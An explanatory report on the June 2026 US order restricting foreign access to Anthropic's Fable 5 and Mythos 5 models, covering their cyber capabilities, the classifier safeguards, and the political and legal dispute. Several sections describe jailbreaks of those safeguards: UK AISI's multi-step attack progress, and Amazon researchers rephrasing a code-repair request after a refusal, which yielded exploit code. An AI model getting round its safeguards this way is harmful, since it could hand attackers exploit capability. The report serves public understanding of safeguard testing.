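# The June 2026 US order restricting foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

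## What were Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and how do US export controls work?

In a letter of 12 June 2026 (the order), the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, that it needed a government license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use its two newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. On 26 June the department let a list of named organizations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the license requirement on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available to users worldwide again from the next day. Anthropic and the government agree on these dates, as shown by the company's account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and the government's own words in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return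 of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. They disagreed sharply about how serious the underlying security problem was.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview, but said it would not put the model on general sale because of cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the flaws attackers use to break into systems. It also reported that the company had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of previously unknown flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, was 27 years old and allowed an attacker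 to crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it.

Anthropic gave the model to defenders first, through a program called Project Glasswing. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Amazon's cloud division (a report by Amazon researchers later prompted the order). More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the work. On the day of the announcement, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic was worried the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

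By early June, the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In that post, dated 2 June, the company added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, so the program was already international when the government restricted foreign access. Anthropic also wrote that a general release of such a model would require highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

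One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and wrote that its safeguards were now robust enough. It credited months of work, and later added that it had doubled the number of people on the problem in the final month by moving staff from other teams. Even so, the two posts suggest that the company reached its judgment late.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. They share their weights, the numbers that are set during training and that anyone with enough computing power can use to run a copy of the model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards. In Mythos 5, Anthropic lifted the safeguards against cyber misuse, and it offered that version only to users who already had Mythos Preview, a group that Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described as a small set of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Customers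 did not receive the weights of either version. They used the models through Anthropic's apps or its API, sending prompts over the internet and receiving answers while the weights stayed on the provider's servers.

Tests of the model without its safeguards show most clearly how much the safeguards hold back. In one, Anthropic had the model try to turn known crashes into a working attack on an old version of the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, with some of the browser's defenses removed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that came with the launch, gives a success rate of 88.4% over 250 trials for Mythos 5, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, until then the company's most capable public model. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran Mythos 5 against a simulated company network, and the model completed the attack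 from beginning to end in six of ten attempts. The institute judged it capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once it was already inside, but warned that the simulations had no human defenders.

### Fable 5's safeguards at launch

The main barrier in Fable 5 is a set of safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as potentially harmful. For cybersecurity, a probe first screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while working on an answer. A separate language model trained for this purpose then checks anything suspicious, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked.

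In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request falls back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, and the user is notified of the switch. By default, the API rejects the request and returns a reason, and developers who want the fallback must set it up themselves. Anthropic reported in its launch post that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

The launch post lists three areas that trigger the classifiers.

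- **Cybersecurity.** The classifiers cover the writing of attack code and hacking more broadly, such as scouting a target or moving from one machine to the next inside a network. They also block "dual-use" work, which could serve a defender as well as an attacker. Anthropic pointed security professionals to Opus 4.8 for that.
- **Biology and chemistry.** Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about bioweapons. For Fable 5 it sent most requests in both fields to Opus 4.8, harmless ones included, because it no longer trusted the narrow block to be enough. It promised a separate program for vetted biomedical researchers.
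- **Distillation.** This is a way of copying a model: someone sends it a huge number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Anthropic said it had already caught large-scale attempts to do this for competing models in authoritarian countries.

The system card adds a fourth area, work on building frontier language models, which Anthropic restricted because it worried about speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. Anthropic rewrote that part of the card two days after launch, after changing the safeguard to fall back to an Opus model, as the safeguards for the other three areas do.

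Anthropic knowingly set these safeguards to block too much. The classifiers also stop requests that are probably innocent so that fewer dangerous ones slip through, an excess Anthropic later described as a "safety margin". The margin matters for what came next because it affects how serious a jailbreak is. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. It is "narrow" if it unlocks one behavior and "universal" if it unlocks a whole class. By Anthropic's reasoning, a narrow jailbreak may only unlock answers within the safety margin, which would have done no harm anyway.

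Before launch, Anthropic ran a bounty with the security startup Gray Swan that paid outsiders for successful jailbreaks of the safeguards. By 5 June the public part had drawn about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimated took some 1,000 hours of effort. Two attempts worked, each on a single fairly simple task, and neither was a universal jailbreak. Anthropic acknowledged that the public contestants were attacking Opus 4.8 fitted with similar classifiers, and that they could neither automate their attacks through the API nor rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could rewind, completed 5% of a set of short cyber tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8 with that model's usual safeguards.

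UK AISI got further, developing a jailbreak within a few hours that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After roughly two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model through several steps of a longer attack, but not reliably through a whole one. They were still working on it when Anthropic released the model.

In the launch post, Anthropic called it "likely impossible" to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and said its safeguards aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone could use them at scale. In the system card, it said it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be "perfectly robust". Three days after launch, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it suspected no provider could currently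 achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks.

Anthropic began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days so that it could detect successful attacks afterwards. It hoped to catch, among others, attacks spread over many requests that each look harmless. The policy covered business customers and people who used the models through other companies' cloud services. Anthropic promised to log every time a person looked at the data, to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train models on it. The company admitted that the policy hurt it somewhat with customers.

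Anthropic has since replaced both models with newer versions. In October 2026 it moved Glasswing's members into the Cyber Verification Program, a broader scheme with three levels of access.

### How export controls work

An export control is a legal requirement to get government permission, called a license, before sending certain goods, software or technology to foreign countries or people. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the legal basis for US controls on items with both civilian and military uses. Under that act, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Breaking these regulations can bring civil and criminal penalties, and Lutnick threatened Anthropic with both, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*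 (2026).

BIS decides which exports need a license in two main ways. It keeps a list that sorts products and technologies into numbered categories, and an item's category helps determine which destinations it needs a license for. BIS can also require a license because of who will use an item or what they will use it for, even if the item is not on the list.

New rules of either kind can take months when BIS publishes a draft and collects public comments. BIS can act faster by sending an is-informed letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a license for a particular item. The requirement applies immediately. The law firm Mayer Brown's note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order was a letter of this type.

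"Export" has a wider meaning in the EAR than in ordinary speech. Shipping something out of the United States is an export, sending it from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and passing it to a new user inside the same foreign country is an in-country transfer. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, that is a deemed export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, an employer who gives controlled source code to an Indian engineer working in California on a temporary visa is treated as having exported it to India.

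Under the EAR, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any company or other body not incorporated in the United States. An Indian engineer with a green card is therefore not a foreign person. The definition depends on legal status, which companies that ask their online users only for an email address and a credit card usually do not know.

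The concept of deemed exports is hard to apply to AI. If the weights are controlled at all, an employee who handles them directly has probably received controlled technology. But a customer who types a question and reads the reply never sees the weights, and the central legal question about the order became whether that customer has received an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* takes its title from this question.

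Until June 2026, US export controls on AI applied almost exclusively to chips. The United States restricted sales to China of the advanced processors used to train and run large models, and BIS had blocked some of those sales with is-informed letters, as the law professor Rozenshtein recounted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). BIS tried to go further only once, when it issued the AI Diffusion Rule under President Biden. The rule would have added a category for model weights to the control list, but BIS rescinded it under President Trump in May 2025, so no such category existed when Anthropic launched Fable 5. Rozenshtein described the June 2026 order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

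### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic was already in court against another part of the administration when the order arrived. It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War), directed his officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this chronology from the appeals court's later opinion.

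The government responded by designating Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label for suppliers whose products could endanger the systems that depend on them. On 27 February and 3 March, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Trump and Hegseth also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently and banned defense contractors from any business with the company, military or not. Anthropic argues that the government is shutting it out for disagreeing with the administration, as Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a military that relies on an AI supplier cannot plan properly if the supplier keeps a say over lawful uses.

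Hegseth had invoked two separate laws, so two courts heard the dispute, and they ruled in opposite ways. In California, a federal judge suspended one designation on 26 March and set it aside on 27 August, calling the government's record "slim". The challenge to the other designation went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. That court declined in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, and heard argument on 19 May, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon, finding "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a security risk.

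Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

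On 12 June, one designation was suspended, the other was in force, and the appeals court had yet to rule. Rozenshtein wrote that, at worst, the order could look to Anthropic like another step in a campaign to punish the company. David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, presented the order as a reluctant last resort over a real security flaw.

### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the foreign-access order, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) that the White House had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing. The executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test of AI models' ability to carry out cyber operations,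 with the director of the National Security Agency deciding which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials had the same 60 days to set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before release.

The 30 days end when a developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", which for a program like Glasswing could be months before the public release. Anthropic had been doing some of this without a formal framework. It says it worked with the US government in the weeks before 9 June to test Fable 5's safeguards.

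Under a clause in the executive order, nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or permit for developing or releasing new ones. The clause limits only what officials may do under that section and does not change their powers under other laws. The 60 days would have ended on 1 August, but on 12 June the Commerce Department turned to export control law.

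## How did the order come about, and what did it say?

The order reached Anthropic a day after Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic confirmed on 30 June that the order came after the government learned of a report by those researchers. Amazon did not confirm that it had spoken to officials about the models. Most of these details come from unnamed people close to the White House, Anthropic or Amazon.

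### Tension before the launch

Some officials wanted export controls before Fable 5 came out. The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* says the Washington Post, citing two anonymous White House officials, reported that the administration had been considering such controls for several weeks.

The friction came from the growth of Project Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a Fortune reconstruction that draws partly on the Post, recounts that Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organizations due to receive Mythos, many of them overseas. The administration approved the list. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. According to the Post, this damaged the security agencies'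 trust in Anthropic, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before the launch on 9 June.

Wired later identified the company as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. SK Telecom said there was no basis for linking it to China. The White House told Axios that it had first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this case, a couple of weeks before the order. A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked the carrier's access without any such threat (both in Axios' *They screwed us*, 2026). Gizmodo pointed out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Washington Post. The Post disclosed this in its story, which gives Amazon's warning a smaller role than other accounts do.

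The two sides also disagree about whether the government cleared Fable 5 for release. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times and that the government "did not object". A person close to the company went further in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, saying that Anthropic had received approval. The executive order of 2 June had not yet produced a formal process for approving models.

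Officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" that executive order. According to several sources in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the government had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be its first test case.

### From the launch to Amazon's warning, 9 to 11 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. The same day, Xander Davies, who leads the UK AISI team that attacks models to find their weaknesses, described the team's jailbreak work on X. The institute reported "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak. After the order, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a belief that this work was the cause, but said the connection was unclear and cited a Wall Street Journal report that pointed to Amazon. After the launch, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator also claimed to have got harmful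 cybersecurity and chemistry content out of Fable 5. Anthropic disputed this claim, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

Amazon's report was probably the trigger. Anthropic had already described the UK institute's jailbreak in the system card, so it was not news by the end of the week. The techniques also differ. Davies wrote of extracting malicious answers, while Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, describes the technique at issue as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. That matches Anthropic's later description of the Amazon report. Administration officials also named Amazon when they spoke to FOX Business.

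Anthropic said on 30 June that the Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and that in one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's 12 June statement had mentioned the vulnerabilities but not that code.

Herrera and Nolan wrote that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. It is less clear why Amazon was testing the model. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on it, but Nolan (2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*) could not establish whether Amazon had acted on a White House request or on its own.

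On Thursday, 11 June, Jassy brought up the jailbreak on a call that White House officials had scheduled to discuss something else, two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan. The officials encouraged him to take it to Bessent. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos, largely because AI-driven cyberattacks could endanger the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. According to the same sources, Jassy also stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies.

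Other accounts differ in the details. Axios reported in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share the report itself. PBS reported that Jassy gave his warning on Friday and that the president agreed with the concern. Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026) cited an unnamed person who confirmed Jassy's involvement. An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not share the details.

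Axios also reported that at least five other companies, which it did not name, called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. FOX Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic contradicts this. It said on 12 June that, as far as it understood, someone had shared one potential jailbreak with the government, and on 30 June that Amazon's technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos. It is plausible that officials heard from more than one company, because Reuters' source described Jassy as one of several technology leaders who had raised concerns. However, only FOX Business reported that the other companies brought jailbreaks of their own.

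Amazon had a lot to lose from a crackdown on Anthropic. GeekWire reported that Amazon had invested $13 billion in the company since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more. Herrera and Nolan could not determine whether Jassy expected his warning to lead to export controls.

### Friday, 12 June

Anthropic said the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, and a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The only accounts of what happened earlier that day come from unnamed sources.

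Politico reported several calls between Amodei and senior officials, including Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* reports, citing Politico, that Bessent and Cairncross told Amodei the NSA had verified the jailbreak, and that they treated this as proof that the model should be taken down. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow. Nolan, also citing Politico, writes that Bessent told Amodei he was making a bad decision.

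| Time (Eastern) | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the day | Officials spend hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model | An official, to Axios |
| 1 pm | The government calls Anthropic and gives it 90 minutes to take both models down | An Anthropic source, to Axios |
| Not given | Amodei talks to Bessent and Cairncross | Politico, relayed by Nolan and Forecast International |
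| 5:21 pm | The letter arrives | Anthropic, on the record |
| About 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable 5 | Axios |

Axios, Fortune and FOX Business all cite someone at or close to Anthropic as the source for the 90-minute deadline, and they may have spoken to the same person. They place the deadline in the first phone call, before any legal order existed. Some later accounts attach it to the letter instead. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's commentary, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the order. That does not fit the other reported times. Anthropic said the order took effect immediately, and it shut the models off more than four and a half hours after the letter came. If the deadline did run from 1 pm, it expired at 2:30 pm, almost three hours before the government sent the letter.

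Accounts also conflict over how the day began. The official who spoke to Axios described hours of talks early on Friday, whereas the Anthropic source described a call at 1 pm with no details beyond the words "national security threat". A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the government had not previously indicated that it saw Fable 5 as such a threat. In a letter of 18 June published by Representative Liccardo's office (2026), four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick when officials had first raised their concerns with Anthropic, and whether they had asked it to pause or fix the model before the government's letter.

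The government made the decision quickly and without the wider consultation that sometimes precedes new controls. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one.

### The terms of the letter

Lutnick addressed the letter to Amodei. The government does not publish is-informed letters, as Just Security explained, but Reuters and Bloomberg both saw copies of this one. Bloomberg also published a copy, according to a press report reposted by Representative Liccardo's office.

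According to the text quoted by Bloomberg and reprinted by News Times, Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license", which the department grants in response to a specific application, before it exported, reexported or transferred either model. Lutnick expressly included deemed exports and deemed reexports. A deemed reexport is the release of controlled technology in one foreign country to a citizen of another. He said the requirement would last "until further notice" and explained how to apply.

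The order applied "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Under that wording, either the user's location or the user's legal status was enough to require a license. A license would have been needed for an American using Fable 5 in Paris or an Indian engineer in California on a temporary visa, but not for a green-card holder in California. Some coverage missed this, including Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), which said the order limited the models to US citizens. The letter made no exception for allied countries or for Anthropic's own foreign employees.

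Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic failed to comply. He did not order the company to cut off Americans inside the United States.

News organizations described Lutnick's reasons differently. Reuters reported that he wrote of a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions, but cited laws that let the government control civilian technology an adversary's military could use for intelligence purposes. The two reports are compatible if Lutnick named a type of risk without giving facts showing it was present. Anthropic's complaint that the letter lacked "specific details" supports this reading. The four House members also asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding. They understood the letter to rely on a section of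 the EAR about military-intelligence uses and on powers over emerging technologies in ECRA. Whether those provisions cover a model that customers use over the internet is a separate legal question. In the August *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by Senator Gillibrand's office, a group of senators described the national security concern as "undisclosed" at the time of the order.

The reason in Lutnick's letter also differed from the one officials gave reporters. The letter was about who might get hold of the models abroad, while the officials talked about a jailbreak, which would work for American and foreign users alike. The likely connection is that a jailbreak could give a foreign intelligence service some of the abilities Anthropic meant to reserve for Glasswing partners, but Anthropic had to infer this from conversations with officials.

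Albergotti reported a more direct connection to China, based on one anonymous source. The source, a person familiar with the matter, told him that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had already accessed Mythos. He could not learn which group it was or how it had got in. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls. Forecast International found the report curious because the government would plausibly have shared such information with Anthropic.

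There is even less support for a story that Mythos broke into classified NSA systems during an authorized test on 11 June, and that this prompted the controls. The news site it-daily repeated the story in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Allegedly Breaches NSA Systems*. Neither Anthropic's statements nor the detailed reconstructions by Axios and Fortune mention such a test.

### Did Anthropic refuse to fix the flaw?

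David Sacks gave the fullest public version of the administration's case in a post on X on Saturday, 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused". The administration then "reluctantly" imposed the export control, he wrote. Sacks also accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety, and said he found it hard to understand how the company could call a jailbreak of what he termed a cyberweapon "not serious". The newsletter thezvi reproduces the post with critical commentary. Sacks introduced his account as what he believed to be true after talking to people inside and outside government, so it appears to be second-hand on the crucial point of what Amodei said.

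Unnamed officials were harsher. One told FOX Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls, and claimed that the company had described Amodei as unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to the company denied that there had been any retreat and said that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had at first declined to act and dismissed the problem as "not a real issue".

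Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a potential narrow jailbreak. People close to the company told Axios and FOX Business that it never refused to fix anything. But Anthropic knew more than the government had told it. In its statement that night, it said it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed was the basis for the order. By the next day it had also shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the contents. If Amazon promptly notified Anthropic, as Herrera and Nolan wrote, Anthropic may have known about the technique before officials called, although none of these accounts gives the time.

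The two versions partly overlap. Both sides agree that Amodei argued the finding was minor. Fable 5 stayed online until about 10 pm, so Anthropic did not withdraw it when officials first asked. Anthropic's supporters deny the narrower claim that it refused to repair the flaw. An official who wanted the model offline that afternoon could hear Amodei's argument as a refusal, while Amodei could see it as a request for evidence before withdrawing a product that Anthropic said was deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

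Officials gave differing accounts of what they had asked Anthropic to do. Sacks described a choice between fixing the jailbreak and withdrawing the model. An official quoted on Friday in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the government had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government's own national security systems were "hardened", perhaps within a few weeks. A patch from Anthropic would not have met that condition. Herrera and Nolan summarized other press accounts from that weekend, in which officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. The commentary in thezvi pointed out that Anthropic could quickly block one known technique but could not promise that no one would ever find another.

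Anthropic's public positions made its resistance harder to defend politically. Earlier in June, in an essay quoted by Forecast International, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment showed unacceptable risks in any of four areas, including cybersecurity. He also said this power needed protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic repeated the principle on 12 June and said the order violated it because the government had not followed a transparent, fair process set out in law.

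### The claim of retaliation

Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some people in the industry saw the order as a further attempt to punish Anthropic after its dispute with the Pentagon. In February Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Two days after the order, Hegseth posted that his department had kicked Anthropic out of its building "forever", and that every passing day proved the department right (Fortune, 2026). But Hegseth runs a different department, and his satisfaction afterwards is weak evidence of why the Commerce Department acted.

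The administration denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute. Sacks wrote that people who linked the two were wrong, and a White House official told Axios that they were completely unrelated. Kessler told Congress in July that the restrictions were based on national security concerns, according to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026).

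The timing gives the denials some support. Officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that parts of the administration had spent recent weeks looking for a way out of the Pentagon dispute, and Axios credited the White House with leading the improvement in relations. The warning came from one of Anthropic's largest investors, which had little reason to help a political campaign against the company. Anthropic's statement that night called the order a "misunderstanding" and did not allege retaliation. Dean Ball, a policy expert who had briefly worked in the Trump administration, was highly critical of the order but wrote that he could not tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

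Resentment probably affected how officials responded, even if it did not start the process. "They screwed us," an administration official told Axios, adding that people who had argued for giving Anthropic another chance now doubted that decision. Another source suggested that an "attitude fix" might resolve the matter if Anthropic could not make its models impossible to jailbreak. Axios' sources blamed the hasty use of a crude measure on the clash of personalities and the speed of the technology. These accounts suggest that Anthropic's tone influenced officials alongside the technical finding, which is different from retaliation over the Pentagon contract.

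Trump soon sounded friendlier than his officials. In an Axios interview released on 19 June, he said Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" after the order, as reported in Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). Asked whether the company was a threat, he said, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe," according to Quartz (2026).

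## How serious was the safeguard failure behind the order?

The public evidence suggests that the failure was minor. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to help with tasks that its safeguards were supposed to block, but nobody has publicly shown that the results gave an attacker anything that weaker models would not. It is less clear whether the same technique could have unlocked the abilities that Anthropic reserved for Mythos 5. Officials believed it could, but they have not published their evidence.

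### What Amazon's researchers obtained

The most detailed public description comes from Katie Moussouris, the security expert to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, posted three days after the order, she wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the report. The researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model open-source code with flaws already listed in public catalogues, and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused at first, but helped when the researchers made a different request. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested whether the repairs worked.

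Her account does not mention the one piece of exploit code that Anthropic disclosed on 30 June. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) cites several people familiar with Amazon's concerns, who said the concerns centered on Fable 5's ability to write "proofs of concept". A proof of concept is a short program that shows a flaw is real by triggering it. Security teams use such programs to understand a flaw and to check that a repair works. Moussouris and Anthropic may therefore be describing the same code when she refers to tests and Anthropic refers to a demonstration of an exploit, but they could also be describing different code. Some proofs of concept only crash a program, while others take over a machine, and no public account specifies which kind Amazon obtained.

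The choice of test material limits what the experiment could show. Catalogued flaws may have been in the model's training data. Planted flaws are new to the model, but they are only as hard to find as the researchers made them. Nobody has reported that Fable 5 found a previously unknown flaw in software that people use. Mythos Preview caused alarm in April because it had found such flaws. On the night of the order, Anthropic called the flaws in the demonstration it had reviewed "previously known" and "minor". That description does not obviously cover the planted flaws.

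### How other models compared

Anthropic's main defense was that weaker models could do the same things. On 30 June it reported that many of them could identify the same flaws, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic also tested whether eight models could reproduce the single exploit demonstration, and all of them could: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, along with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, so the demonstration cannot have been very difficult.

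The company had also said on 12 June that other public models could find the flaws without any bypass. If so, an attacker would have had no reason to jailbreak Fable 5 to find them.

Two outside experts who knew something about Amazon's work supported this. Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that other frontier models would find the same bugs. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. But neither reported running the comparison.

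Anthropic's posts also omit details needed to check the result, including the prompts, the number of attempts and how often each model succeeded. "Could identify" might mean every time or once in fifty tries. Anthropic also did not say how much help the models received, and the task is much easier if someone points the model to the right part of the code.

### What officials concluded

David Sacks described the finding as much more serious. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that the jailbreak got through the guardrails separating the consumer model from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. He called Mythos a cyberweapon and said Anthropic itself had lobbied for the government to regulate it as one. On this view, any hole in the guardrails is serious because it could give users access to Mythos's cyber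 capabilities.

Unnamed sources made similar claims. Some told Axios that Amazon's report showed that researchers had reached "portions" of Mythos that posed a national security threat, and FOX Business reported that the workaround gave access to the model's full cyber abilities. Moussouris's description of the report supports neither claim.

The strongest support for the government's position is that its own specialists examined the finding. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that officials treated the NSA's check of Amazon's results as proof, and that a US official later said the government had also run its own tests. The NSA has the expertise to judge such a finding, but these officials did not say whether it had shown that the technique was dangerous or only that it worked.

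### What outside security researchers concluded

Moussouris denied that Amazon had found a bypass. She wrote that defenders need AI that can repair flaws, explain the repairs and write tests for them. She called this "the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security". She thought the behavior could not be meaningfully fixed without making the model worse for defenders.

She is well qualified to judge. She created the Pentagon's first bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, but she told The Atlantic, in a passage Willison (2026) quotes, that the company was not paying her. The administration reportedly responded by calling her a "radical Democrat", which does not address her reading of the report.

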